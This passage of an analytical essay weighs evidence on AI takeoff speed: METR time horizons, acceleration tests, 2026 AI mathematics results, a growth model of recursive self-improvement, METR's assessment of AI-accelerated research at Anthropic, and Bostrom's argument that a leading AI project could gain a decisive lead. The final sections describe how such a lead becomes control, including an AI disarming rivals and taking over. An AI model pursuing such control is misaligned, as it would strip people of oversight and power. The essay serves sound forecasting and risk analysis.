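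The bet also tested the speed of progress more than its smoothness. A year before the gold medals, Google DeepMind's systems had scored at silver-medal level, one point below the gold threshold, and needed up to three days for some problems. A slightly worse version did come first, as Christiano's theory implied, but both came sooner than he expected.

### How long a task can AI do?

One contest can't show how AI as a whole progressed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has the longest record of that progress. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure called the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would typically take a person.

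METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the testers estimate it. They pay professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the geometric mean of the successful attempts gives the human time, t. The AI then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

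p(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. The horizon measures difficulty by how long tasks take people, and the AI usually works several times faster on the tasks it completes. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

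GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of a few seconds. The best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. It found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of tenfold growth a year.

The horizon's doubling time used to be longer. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (August 2025) put it at about 210 days over the long run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought that a big increase in reinforcement learning might raise the horizon to eight hours by then. Companies made that increase, and several trained models much larger than GPT-4, but he saw no very large jump.

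*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent however the analysis treated uncertainty in the human times. The horizons were much less certain, and a plausible systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be off if METR used stronger people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. Still, the record shows years of measurable improvement, from horizons of seconds to more than a day, which should surprise anyone who believes in a sudden leap.

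A separate analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), looked for breaks in the trend on four measures: a general capability index, METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers tried eight curves on each measure, ranging from a straight line, y = a + bt, to a hyperbola, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which rises to infinity at the date t₀. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the process.

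Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, the exception being WeirdML. Two straight lines fit the accelerating measures best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which first appeared in 2024 and write out a long chain of working before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so the test doesn't show whether progress will keep speeding up.

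There was a jump in 2024, but it was uneven and small compared with the step from chimpanzee to human. The three measures that accelerated lean towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. By contrast, WeirdML gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Ability grew fastest in the areas developers were trying to improve, which gives weak support to Christiano's explanation of the chimpanzee case. The support is weak partly because WeirdML has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models.

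Whether a change looks like a jump also depends on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a unit that stands for the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. An Astral Codex Ten post gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the rate of improvement hasn't changed. Yudkowsky can therefore accept every point on METR's graph and still expect a sudden effect on the world.

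### Human level is not one point

The thought experiment treats intelligence as a single number, which describes current AI poorly. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If a model has a 27-hour horizon in programming and a horizon a thousand times shorter in another kind of work, the shorter one is less than two minutes.

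AI may lag by nearly that much on ordinary office work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolation from benchmarks suggests that the best models of September 2026 could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for real internal work, which works out to about twelve minutes. The comparison is rough because Naam derived the larger figure from a general capability index. Critics also replied that some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Even a much smaller gap would mean that a model can be far above human level on clean, checkable problems and well below it on messy ones.

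Bostrom claimed that an AI that understood language as well as a human adult would probably be at most a "very short step" from doing everything else human intelligence can do. By most practical tests, GPT-4 could understand ordinary text about as well as an educated adult when OpenAI released it in March 2023, though its time horizon was around five minutes. If GPT-4 met Bostrom's condition, the step has taken more than three and a half years and is still incomplete. A defender could say that GPT-4 only seemed to understand, but that is harder to say of the models of 2026, which also lack some human abilities.

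Bostrom was partly right that language, unlike chess, would not be a narrow skill. The training that taught models to read and write also gave them some ability in translation, programming, law and much else.

### Did mathematics jump in 2026?

Mathematics comes closest to the leap the scenarios described. In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, an essay on Schneier on Security, called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread.

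djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. The previous record for a full year was four, so the rate was sixteen times that of the best year before. Nor had AI merely become good at finding exceptions that disprove a conjecture. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

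The October papers were also cheap to produce. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and that a typical result took about three hours of computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI described 63 per cent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens called the results "almost unbelievable" and said one of them had seemed like "complete science fiction".

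That result concerned the Riemann hypothesis, and it is the best evidence that even this burst had a precursor. The hypothesis is about certain inputs, called zeros, at which a particular function equals zero. These zeros all lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the hypothesis places them exactly on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could rule out only a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. OpenAI's model proved that no zero lies beyond 7/8, which by symmetry clears a quarter of the strip. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that nobody had imagined proving an intermediate result this strong without also proving the whole hypothesis. A different company produced the full proof 45 days later.

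A steady rise in ability can produce a burst like this. Famous open problems are the ones that the best people have failed to solve. An AI slightly worse than those people solves almost none of them, but a slightly better one can solve many in quick succession, because it has decades of unsolved problems to work on and can attempt thousands at once. This case supports Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds, since a modest gain in ability had a sudden and very large effect.

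The effect was mostly confined to mathematics, though. In October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's results, but expected some of the ideas to have practical value eventually. In 2023 people were still mocking the leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers. Progress from there to the Riemann hypothesis took about three and a half years, some forty times as long as the month in Yudkowsky's illustration, but a small fraction of the fifty years he attributed to his opponents.

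### The verdict on the climb

The claim that AI would matter little until it leapt to human level *failed*. AI became a huge business while it was still worse than people at most work, and its abilities rose over several years in steps outsiders could measure. The narrower claim, that the distance from a dull human to a genius is small, *held in part*. AI crossed that distance within a few years in mathematics but has not yet fully crossed it in work that depends on judgement.

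Christiano's principle that a worse version comes first has held so far, even for the Riemann hypothesis, although the mathematics came much sooner than he expected. Whether Yudkowsky's "flash" to superintelligence will happen is still *open*, because it depends on what AI does once it can take over AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's study inside Anthropic estimated that progress there was already about twice as fast as before.

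## Is AI now improving itself fast enough to explode?

The doubled pace at Anthropic could be the start of an intelligence explosion or just a temporary speedup at one company. Which it is depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and people have been trying to estimate that since the 1990s.

### Good's argument as an equation

Good's 1965 argument includes no rate of improvement, so his ultraintelligent machine might take a day or a decade to design its first successor. Yudkowsky proposed a rate in a 1996 essay, *Staring into the Singularity*. Computing speed was then doubling about every two years, so he supposed that once computers did the research, the first doubling would take two years. The researchers would then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. These intervals add up to four years, after which computing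 speed would be infinite.

The essay belongs to the early work that Yudkowsky later disowned, and it assumes that each doubling is as easy as the last. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) he focused on that assumption, studying what he called "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. He looked for clues in the growth of our ancestors' brains, in Moore's law and in the record of chess programs. He also proposed that each side of the debate write down its curve of returns, so that some curves could be ruled out by checking them against history. Bostrom's formula, published a year later, divides effort by recalcitrance and also left these returns unknown.

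Forecasters now usually start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed for technology in general:

dA/dt = k R^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of software, meaning how much useful AI work a given stock of chips can do. R is research effort (Bostrom used R for recalcitrance), and k is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k R^λ / A^β. As in Bostrom's fraction, effort is on top and difficulty is underneath.

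The exponent λ describes how much progress increases with more researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the progress, but λ is usually lower because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how fast the easy ideas run out. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth a fixed team can achieve by about 30 per cent.

Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling A doubles the research labour those chips provide, so R rises in step with A and the growth rate becomes k A^(λ−β). It increases over time only if λ is larger than β, or in other words if

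r = λ/β > 1

Each doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose that the first doubling takes six months and β is 0.5:

| λ | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.072 times | 84 months | never ends |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.933 times | 45 months | about 90 months |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.707 times | 19.8 months | about 20 months |

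The last column comes from the formula for a geometric series, 6 / (1 − 2^(β−λ)). The formula describes infinite growth, which no real chip could deliver, so the sums only show when growth would reach some physical limit.

An explosion can therefore be slow. With r at 1.2, the process runs away but takes seven and a half years, which is a soft takeoff by the definition used here. Even with r at 2, it takes 20 months, and most of that time passes before anything dramatic happens. After ten doublings, A is a thousand times its starting level and less than three weeks remain. The last stage looks like Yudkowsky's hard takeoff, but it follows a long acceleration that everyone at the company would have noticed.

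If r is 2, the whole explosion would last a week only if the first doubling of software efficiency took about two days. At the sixfold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, a doubling takes about four and a half months. AI would therefore have to do research some seventy times as fast as the whole industry had, starting the day it took over. Yudkowsky would not have found that speed absurd, but even an AI that fast would have to wait for its experiments to run.

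One can estimate r from history. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Over that period, the density of chips doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled about 4.2 times. Because growth stayed roughly steady, R^λ must have kept pace with A^β, so r was about 21/4.2, or 5.

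That is far above the threshold. Moore's law didn't lead to an explosion because chips weren't doing the research, and because every new generation of chips needed a new factory. But the result shows that ideas can get harder to find even when r is above 1.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI research needs ideas, but it also needs chips to run experiments. In Tadepalli's formula, the exponents are 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, so doubling AI labour with a fixed stock of chips increases total research effort by only 46 per cent. An explosion driven by better software alone therefore needs r to be above 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

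Suppose a lab's research staff doubled every year and its research compute quadrupled, roughly in line with the growth of Anthropic's compute bill. With Tadepalli's exponents, research effort would grow about 2.7-fold a year. If that effort produced sixfold gains in efficiency a year, r would be ln 6 / ln 2.7, or about 1.8, almost exactly at the threshold. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold gains, r would be 2.3, and a slow explosion would follow. With twofold gains, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, r would be 0.7, and progress would fade once people stopped adding chips. The public figures on algorithmic progress don't show which of these cases is right.

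The formula also assumes that enough labour can always make up for missing compute, which may be wrong. Set a lab's present labour L and compute C both to 1, and compare two possible rules:

- R = √(L × C), in which each can replace the other to a fair degree
- R = 2LC / (L + C), in which each badly needs the other

Ten times the labour increases research effort 3.2-fold under the square-root rule, and a million times the labour increases it a thousandfold. Under the other rule, ten times the labour increases research effort 1.8-fold, and no amount of labour can more than double it, so a lab could have a data centre full of genius-level AIs without an intelligence explosion.

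In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to test whether labour can replace compute in AI research. They got opposite answers depending on how they measured compute. Labour replaced it easily when they counted research compute in the ordinary way, but hardly at all when they counted it relative to the size of the leading models. The answer therefore depends on whether an experiment has to be nearly as big as the model it is meant to improve. If it does, a lab can run fewer useful experiments on the same chips each year as models grow, but if small experiments are good enough, AI researchers can run a great many of them. Davidson points out that some innovations have no effect in small runs, which supports the view that compute is a bottleneck.

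Yudkowsky's answer is that a better mind needs less data. In a 2008 essay he wrote that a superintelligence watching an apple fall might have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame of video. Researchers at AI labs do waste experiments, so smarter ones would surely learn more from each. But the laws of physics are short, and there may be no comparably short theory of how a network with a trillion weights will behave after four months of training.

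Time is a constraint as well as the number of chips. Yudkowsky's seed AI could edit a few lines of its own code and run the new version at once. A neural network has no such lines to edit, and developers usually get a much better one by training a new model, which takes months for the largest models. Some improvements don't require a new model, such as more reinforcement learning on an existing one or better software around it. An explosion within hours would have to consist entirely of such improvements, or begin with the discovery of a much faster way to train.

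### What METR found at Anthropic

Until the autumn of 2026, evidence on AI self-improvement came mostly from the AI companies. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that if each line was as good as before, standard economic assumptions imply from this increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled how much a researcher could get done. Others at METR disagreed.

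METR then studied Anthropic much more closely. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. The team saw test scores for unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that it neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

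METR published its conclusions on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted one slope to the scores before October 2025 and another to the later scores. The second slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

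That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how difficulty varies across benchmark tasks, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

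To estimate how much of the speed-up came from AI, METR first looked for other causes. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. By October 2026, however, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

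The most important parts of training still depended on people, although staff described "signs of life" from AI working more autonomously. AI's effect on the research was often mundane. One researcher said people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas.

Outsiders can't check the most important steps. Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), according to the report's redaction statement. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks, which one would need to estimate r. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides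 its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

Still, METR had some reason to think Anthropic's public estimate was cautious. The company's public August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

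The best objection is that Anthropic's recent speedup may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning rather than AI assistance. The blogger nostalgebraist made it after METR's assessment appeared, on a running page of comments, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited that to AI assistance because coding agents were still too weak. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If AI assistance had added a further speedup to the one from reasoning, the frontier should have sped up twice and be moving four times as fast as the original trend. Instead, each company has had one doubling, so Anthropic may just have got the same benefit a year late.

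METR can reply that it saw evidence on causes that nobody else has seen, but readers have to take that on trust. METR also concedes part of the point by saying that other factors mattered in late 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the public graph with a single jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. dprkay thought this fitted quite well. Mowshowitz answers that a jump alone no longer fits once one includes the unreleased models. It seems reasonable to accept that Anthropic sped up, though judging by public data alone, probably by somewhat less than METR's central figure, and to treat the 80 per cent as an informed guess.

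Even if the doubling were real and caused entirely by AI, it would not show that r is above 1. Suppose AI had made research labour ten times as productive and then stopped getting better at research. Progress would jump, then slow as ideas became harder to find. An explosion requires the pace to keep rising without more people or chips, and METR measured only how much it had risen.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

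Later in November, OpenAI released a different kind of evidence. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) records how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and before any reinforcement learning. The measure is log-perplexity, which is the usual loss, −log p, averaged over a test text that OpenAI took from its own code.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) records a prediction loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, where lower is better. A model at about 0.76 began producing the breakthroughs in mathematics. If these figures are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right fragment of text rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for that model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks an "avalanche"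 of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, for METR) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.156 from 0.9 would take about 45 times the compute under the 2020 scaling rule (L ∝ C^−0.05). That rule was derived from ordinary text and may not fit OpenAI's code, but no company increases its compute 45-fold in a year, so better methods must account for much of the fall.

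It is less clear when OpenAI found those methods. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model released around the break in the trend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, ordinary human research accumulated unused, then went into the models within a few months along with a large backlog of compute. The slow earlier trend fits this explanation well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while later training greatly improved OpenAI's models.

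Part of the pattern may also come from the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact. The sevenfold figure also looks odd beside other measures. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two general capability indexes show no matching break. It also reports METR's hypothesis that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which loss doesn't capture. METR gave this hypothesis less review than its usual reports.

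The loss data are good evidence that a lab can make years' worth of pretraining progress within months, which removes one argument against a fast takeoff. They are only weak evidence that AI caused that progress. Someone who believes in the self-improvement loop would have expected a result like this somewhat more than a sceptic, but under gw's explanation, the curve would look almost the same with no help from AI.

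### How soon do forecasters expect an explosion?

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she starts from the doubled pace and estimates how much more labour it would require. Capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve at more than twice the old rate, perhaps two to three times. Researchers also need experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Faster progress has also made new ideas harder to find, so she arrives at roughly tenfold, which would mean each researcher gets ten times as much work done per day.

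Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, about 12, in informal emoji polls. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the agreement between the figures shouldn't count for much. Cotra's squaring step also relies on labour replacing compute fairly well. Under the harsher rule above, no amount of labour could more than double the rate at which methods improve. If METR is right about both the doubling and its cause, that is some evidence that the bottleneck is milder than that rule implies.

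Cotra then notes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Suppose that AI already did all the research and that software efficiency doubled every 2.3 months, twice the pace implied by sixfold annual gains. Under the equation, all the remaining doublings would take about eight months if r is 2, but nearly three years if r is 1.2. A one-year forecast therefore requires a strong feedback loop as well as a fast start, and the conditions for that start are not quite met because people still do essential parts of the research.

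Paul Christiano's estimate is less extreme but still startling, given that he argued for a slow takeoff. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He had recently joined OpenAI's board and was speaking for himself. The estimate is consistent with his 2018 essay, which predicted that progress would visibly accelerate before superintelligence arrived but did not predict that it was far away. If superintelligence did arrive by late 2027, though, his test of a four-year doubling in world output would almost certainly fail.

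The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, are very sensitive to the latest evidence about the loop, and moved back about three years and then forward again within twenty months. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later than its old one, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. A simplified version by Thomas Kwa from February 2026, included in METR's *Notes*, predicted 99 per cent automation of AI research in about 2032. By November 2026, the group's Daniel Kokotajlo again thought full automation was slightly more likely than not in 2027. Mowshowitz reckons that METR's doubling came several months ahead of the original scenario.

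Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks AI's self-improvement loop is far too weak to explode. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he calculates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong just to sustain itself. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter offers a comparison with the first nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom caused an average of 1.0006 more to split. A reaction grows if that number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. On Naam's figures, the equivalent number for AI would be between 0.1 and 0.2. He argues that useful research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that AI may need to keep getting better just to maintain the current pace of progress, because each further gain takes exponentially more resources.

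Naam published this in September, when he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's finding weakens that part of his case, but a weak loop could still produce a one-time doubling. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who also expects AI to automate its own development, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, so METR's result surprised even people who took the loop seriously. Naam warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

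Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes a position between these. In a debate with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he doubted there would be a software-only explosion, in which AI improves its use of a fixed pool of chips and data by many orders of magnitude. He gave it a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an explosion above 50 per cent.

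These forecasts are closer than they sound. An explosion by the deadline would favour a 50 per cent forecast over a 20 per cent one by a factor of 2.5, while no explosion would favour the 20 per cent forecast by a factor of only 1.6. Erdil and Kokotajlo also agreed that a 20 per cent chance is enough to need a serious plan.

### What would settle it?

The simplest test is to repeat METR's measurement. In the example with a first doubling of six months, the pace of progress doubles again after about ten months if r is 2. If r is 1.2, the pace rises by about 15 per cent in a year, and if r is 0.8, it falls by about 13 per cent. METR's present method could detect another doubling, but it couldn't distinguish a slow explosion from a gradual slowdown, since even the narrowest of its ranges runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Companies will also keep adding staff and chips, and any estimate of r has to exclude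 their effect.

Similar access to OpenAI and Google would help assess nostalgebraist's objection. OpenAI has already had its gain from reasoning models, so if AI assistance is now the main driver of progress, OpenAI's models should speed up a second time. The two indexes in METR's December note do not yet show a second speedup.

Labs could resolve much of the compute dispute by giving some research teams extra chips and others extra AI assistance, then comparing how much each group improved a model of realistic size. Anthropic may already have data nearly as good in the material it withheld. There is even less evidence on messy work, which matters because an AI that can run a thousand experiments may be no better than before at choosing which ones are worth running.

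Good's claim that machines would help design better machines has *held in part*: AI now speeds up AI research substantially, but it helps people and doesn't yet replace them. Whether this feedback loop will lead to an explosion is still *open*, as is Yudkowsky's forecast of a takeoff in weeks or hours, because no system has yet taken over the research. The loop did start earlier and more gradually than he expected. By the time AI can do all of the research, it will have been assisting with it for years, and many of the easiest improvements will already have been made.

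## Has one project or system pulled away from the rest?

A gradual start gives rivals time to respond. In the early scenarios, rivals had no such time, so the first project to take off could decide the future for everyone.

### How a lead becomes control

Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton by its power to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could qualify. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. One route was a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology, which might put one agency so far ahead that it could stop others from catching up.

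In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that whether one project pulls away from the rest depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the usual gap between a leader and its nearest follower. To estimate that gap, he looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, including the atomic bomb, satellites and long-range missiles. The follower was behind by roughly 1 to 60 months, which he judged longer than a hard takeoff and shorter than a soft one.

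Suppose capability rises a thousandfold during takeoff, at a steady percentage rate, and the leader starts six months before its rival. While both projects are taking off, the leader is 1000^(6/T) times as capable as its rival, where T is the length of takeoff in months.

| Length of takeoff | Leader's greatest advantage |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 times |
| 2 years | 5.6 times |
| 1 year | 32 times |
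| 3 months | 1,000 times, reached three months before the follower starts |

A rival might cancel a twofold advantage by buying more chips, but not a thousandfold one.

Bostrom added that the rate of progress probably wouldn't be steady. In his example, takeoff lasts a year. The AI takes nine months to reach the crossover point, where it begins to do most of the work of improving itself, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month head start would therefore finish three months before its rival reached the crossover.

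The last step is turning an advantage into control. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not use it to rule the world, although the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both argued for threatening or launching a first strike. Bostrom expected an AI to be less restrained. It would have no internal factions to fear, it might value additional resources no matter how many it already had, and with a large enough lead it could disarm everyone else with little loss to itself.

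Paul Christiano disagreed in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. He argued that new technologies usually spread because an inventor gains more by selling them widely, and that a small group with a head start still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. When a reader objected that an AI could steal what it needed, Christiano answered that governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal the world's.

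Today's projects are much bigger than the one in his example. A 10,000-fold gain on a billion dollars comes to $10 trillion a year. Anthropic is spending about $40 billion a year on compute alone, so by the same crude arithmetic it would need only a 250-fold gain to reach the same total. The growth of the leading companies has made a decisive advantage easier to imagine, but they are now too big to go unnoticed.

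### Do improvements stay local?

A head start lasts longer if followers can't copy the leader, and in 2008 Yudkowsky thought they mostly couldn't. He noted that nobody writing a new AI program bought knowledge from an existing one and plugged it in. Even two AIs with identical code, he argued, would form their own concepts on seeing the same apple, so their thoughts would effectively be in different languages. Changes to an AI's code would be just as hard to trade. If future projects were as unlike each other as those of 2008, he wrote, self-improvements would "definitely stay put, not spread".

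Hanson answered, in a post reprinted by Hanson and Yudkowsky, that the variety would disappear. New technologies start out in a confusing range of styles, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes, before settling on a design that later looks obvious. Companies then compete over small variations and can use each other's improvements.

Hanson was right. Nearly all the leading models are versions of the Transformer, and a better way to train one usually helps with the others. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives him both halves of the dispute, knowledge and code, and observes that people now reuse parts of one trained network in another as a matter of routine. With two models adapted from a common ancestor, one can even average the weights,

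w_new = (w_A + w_B) / 2

and get a working model that combines features of both. This would be hopeless if the two had developed private languages.

But the trick works only for models with a common ancestor. Averaging the weights of two models that different companies trained from scratch would produce a useless model, even if they were the same size. Yudkowsky's point about the apple therefore still holds for separately trained networks, but it matters less than he expected because the networks can all read and write text. In a method called distillation, a developer can put millions of questions to a stronger model and train a weaker one on the answers, without seeing the stronger model's weights. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models.

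Ideas also spread when researchers publish them or change companies. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Several OpenAI staff who had worked on those models left to found Anthropic. Even a secret method may not stay exclusive for long. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained them. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described its method.

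Yudkowsky did better on a related point. He doubted that AI would arrive as a large population of specialists, each with human-level ability in only one field. He argued that an AI with human-like performance only at biology research would be like a world economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. The models that do biology research in 2026 also write programs and translate novels.

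He also warned that shared progress wouldn't necessarily protect people. AIs might trade improvements freely among themselves, but none of those improvements would work in a human brain. Hanson won the argument about sharing, which bears on whether one AI beats the others but is little evidence about whether humans stay in charge of any of them.

### How far ahead are the leaders?

No American company has held a long lead over the others. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, measured against the frontier's trend since April 2024, OpenAI has ranged from 1.6 months ahead to 5.7 months behind, and Google DeepMind from 0.6 months ahead to 7.2 months behind. These gaps are like the short ones in Bostrom's list, closer to that in the race for the first satellite than to that in the race for the atomic bomb.

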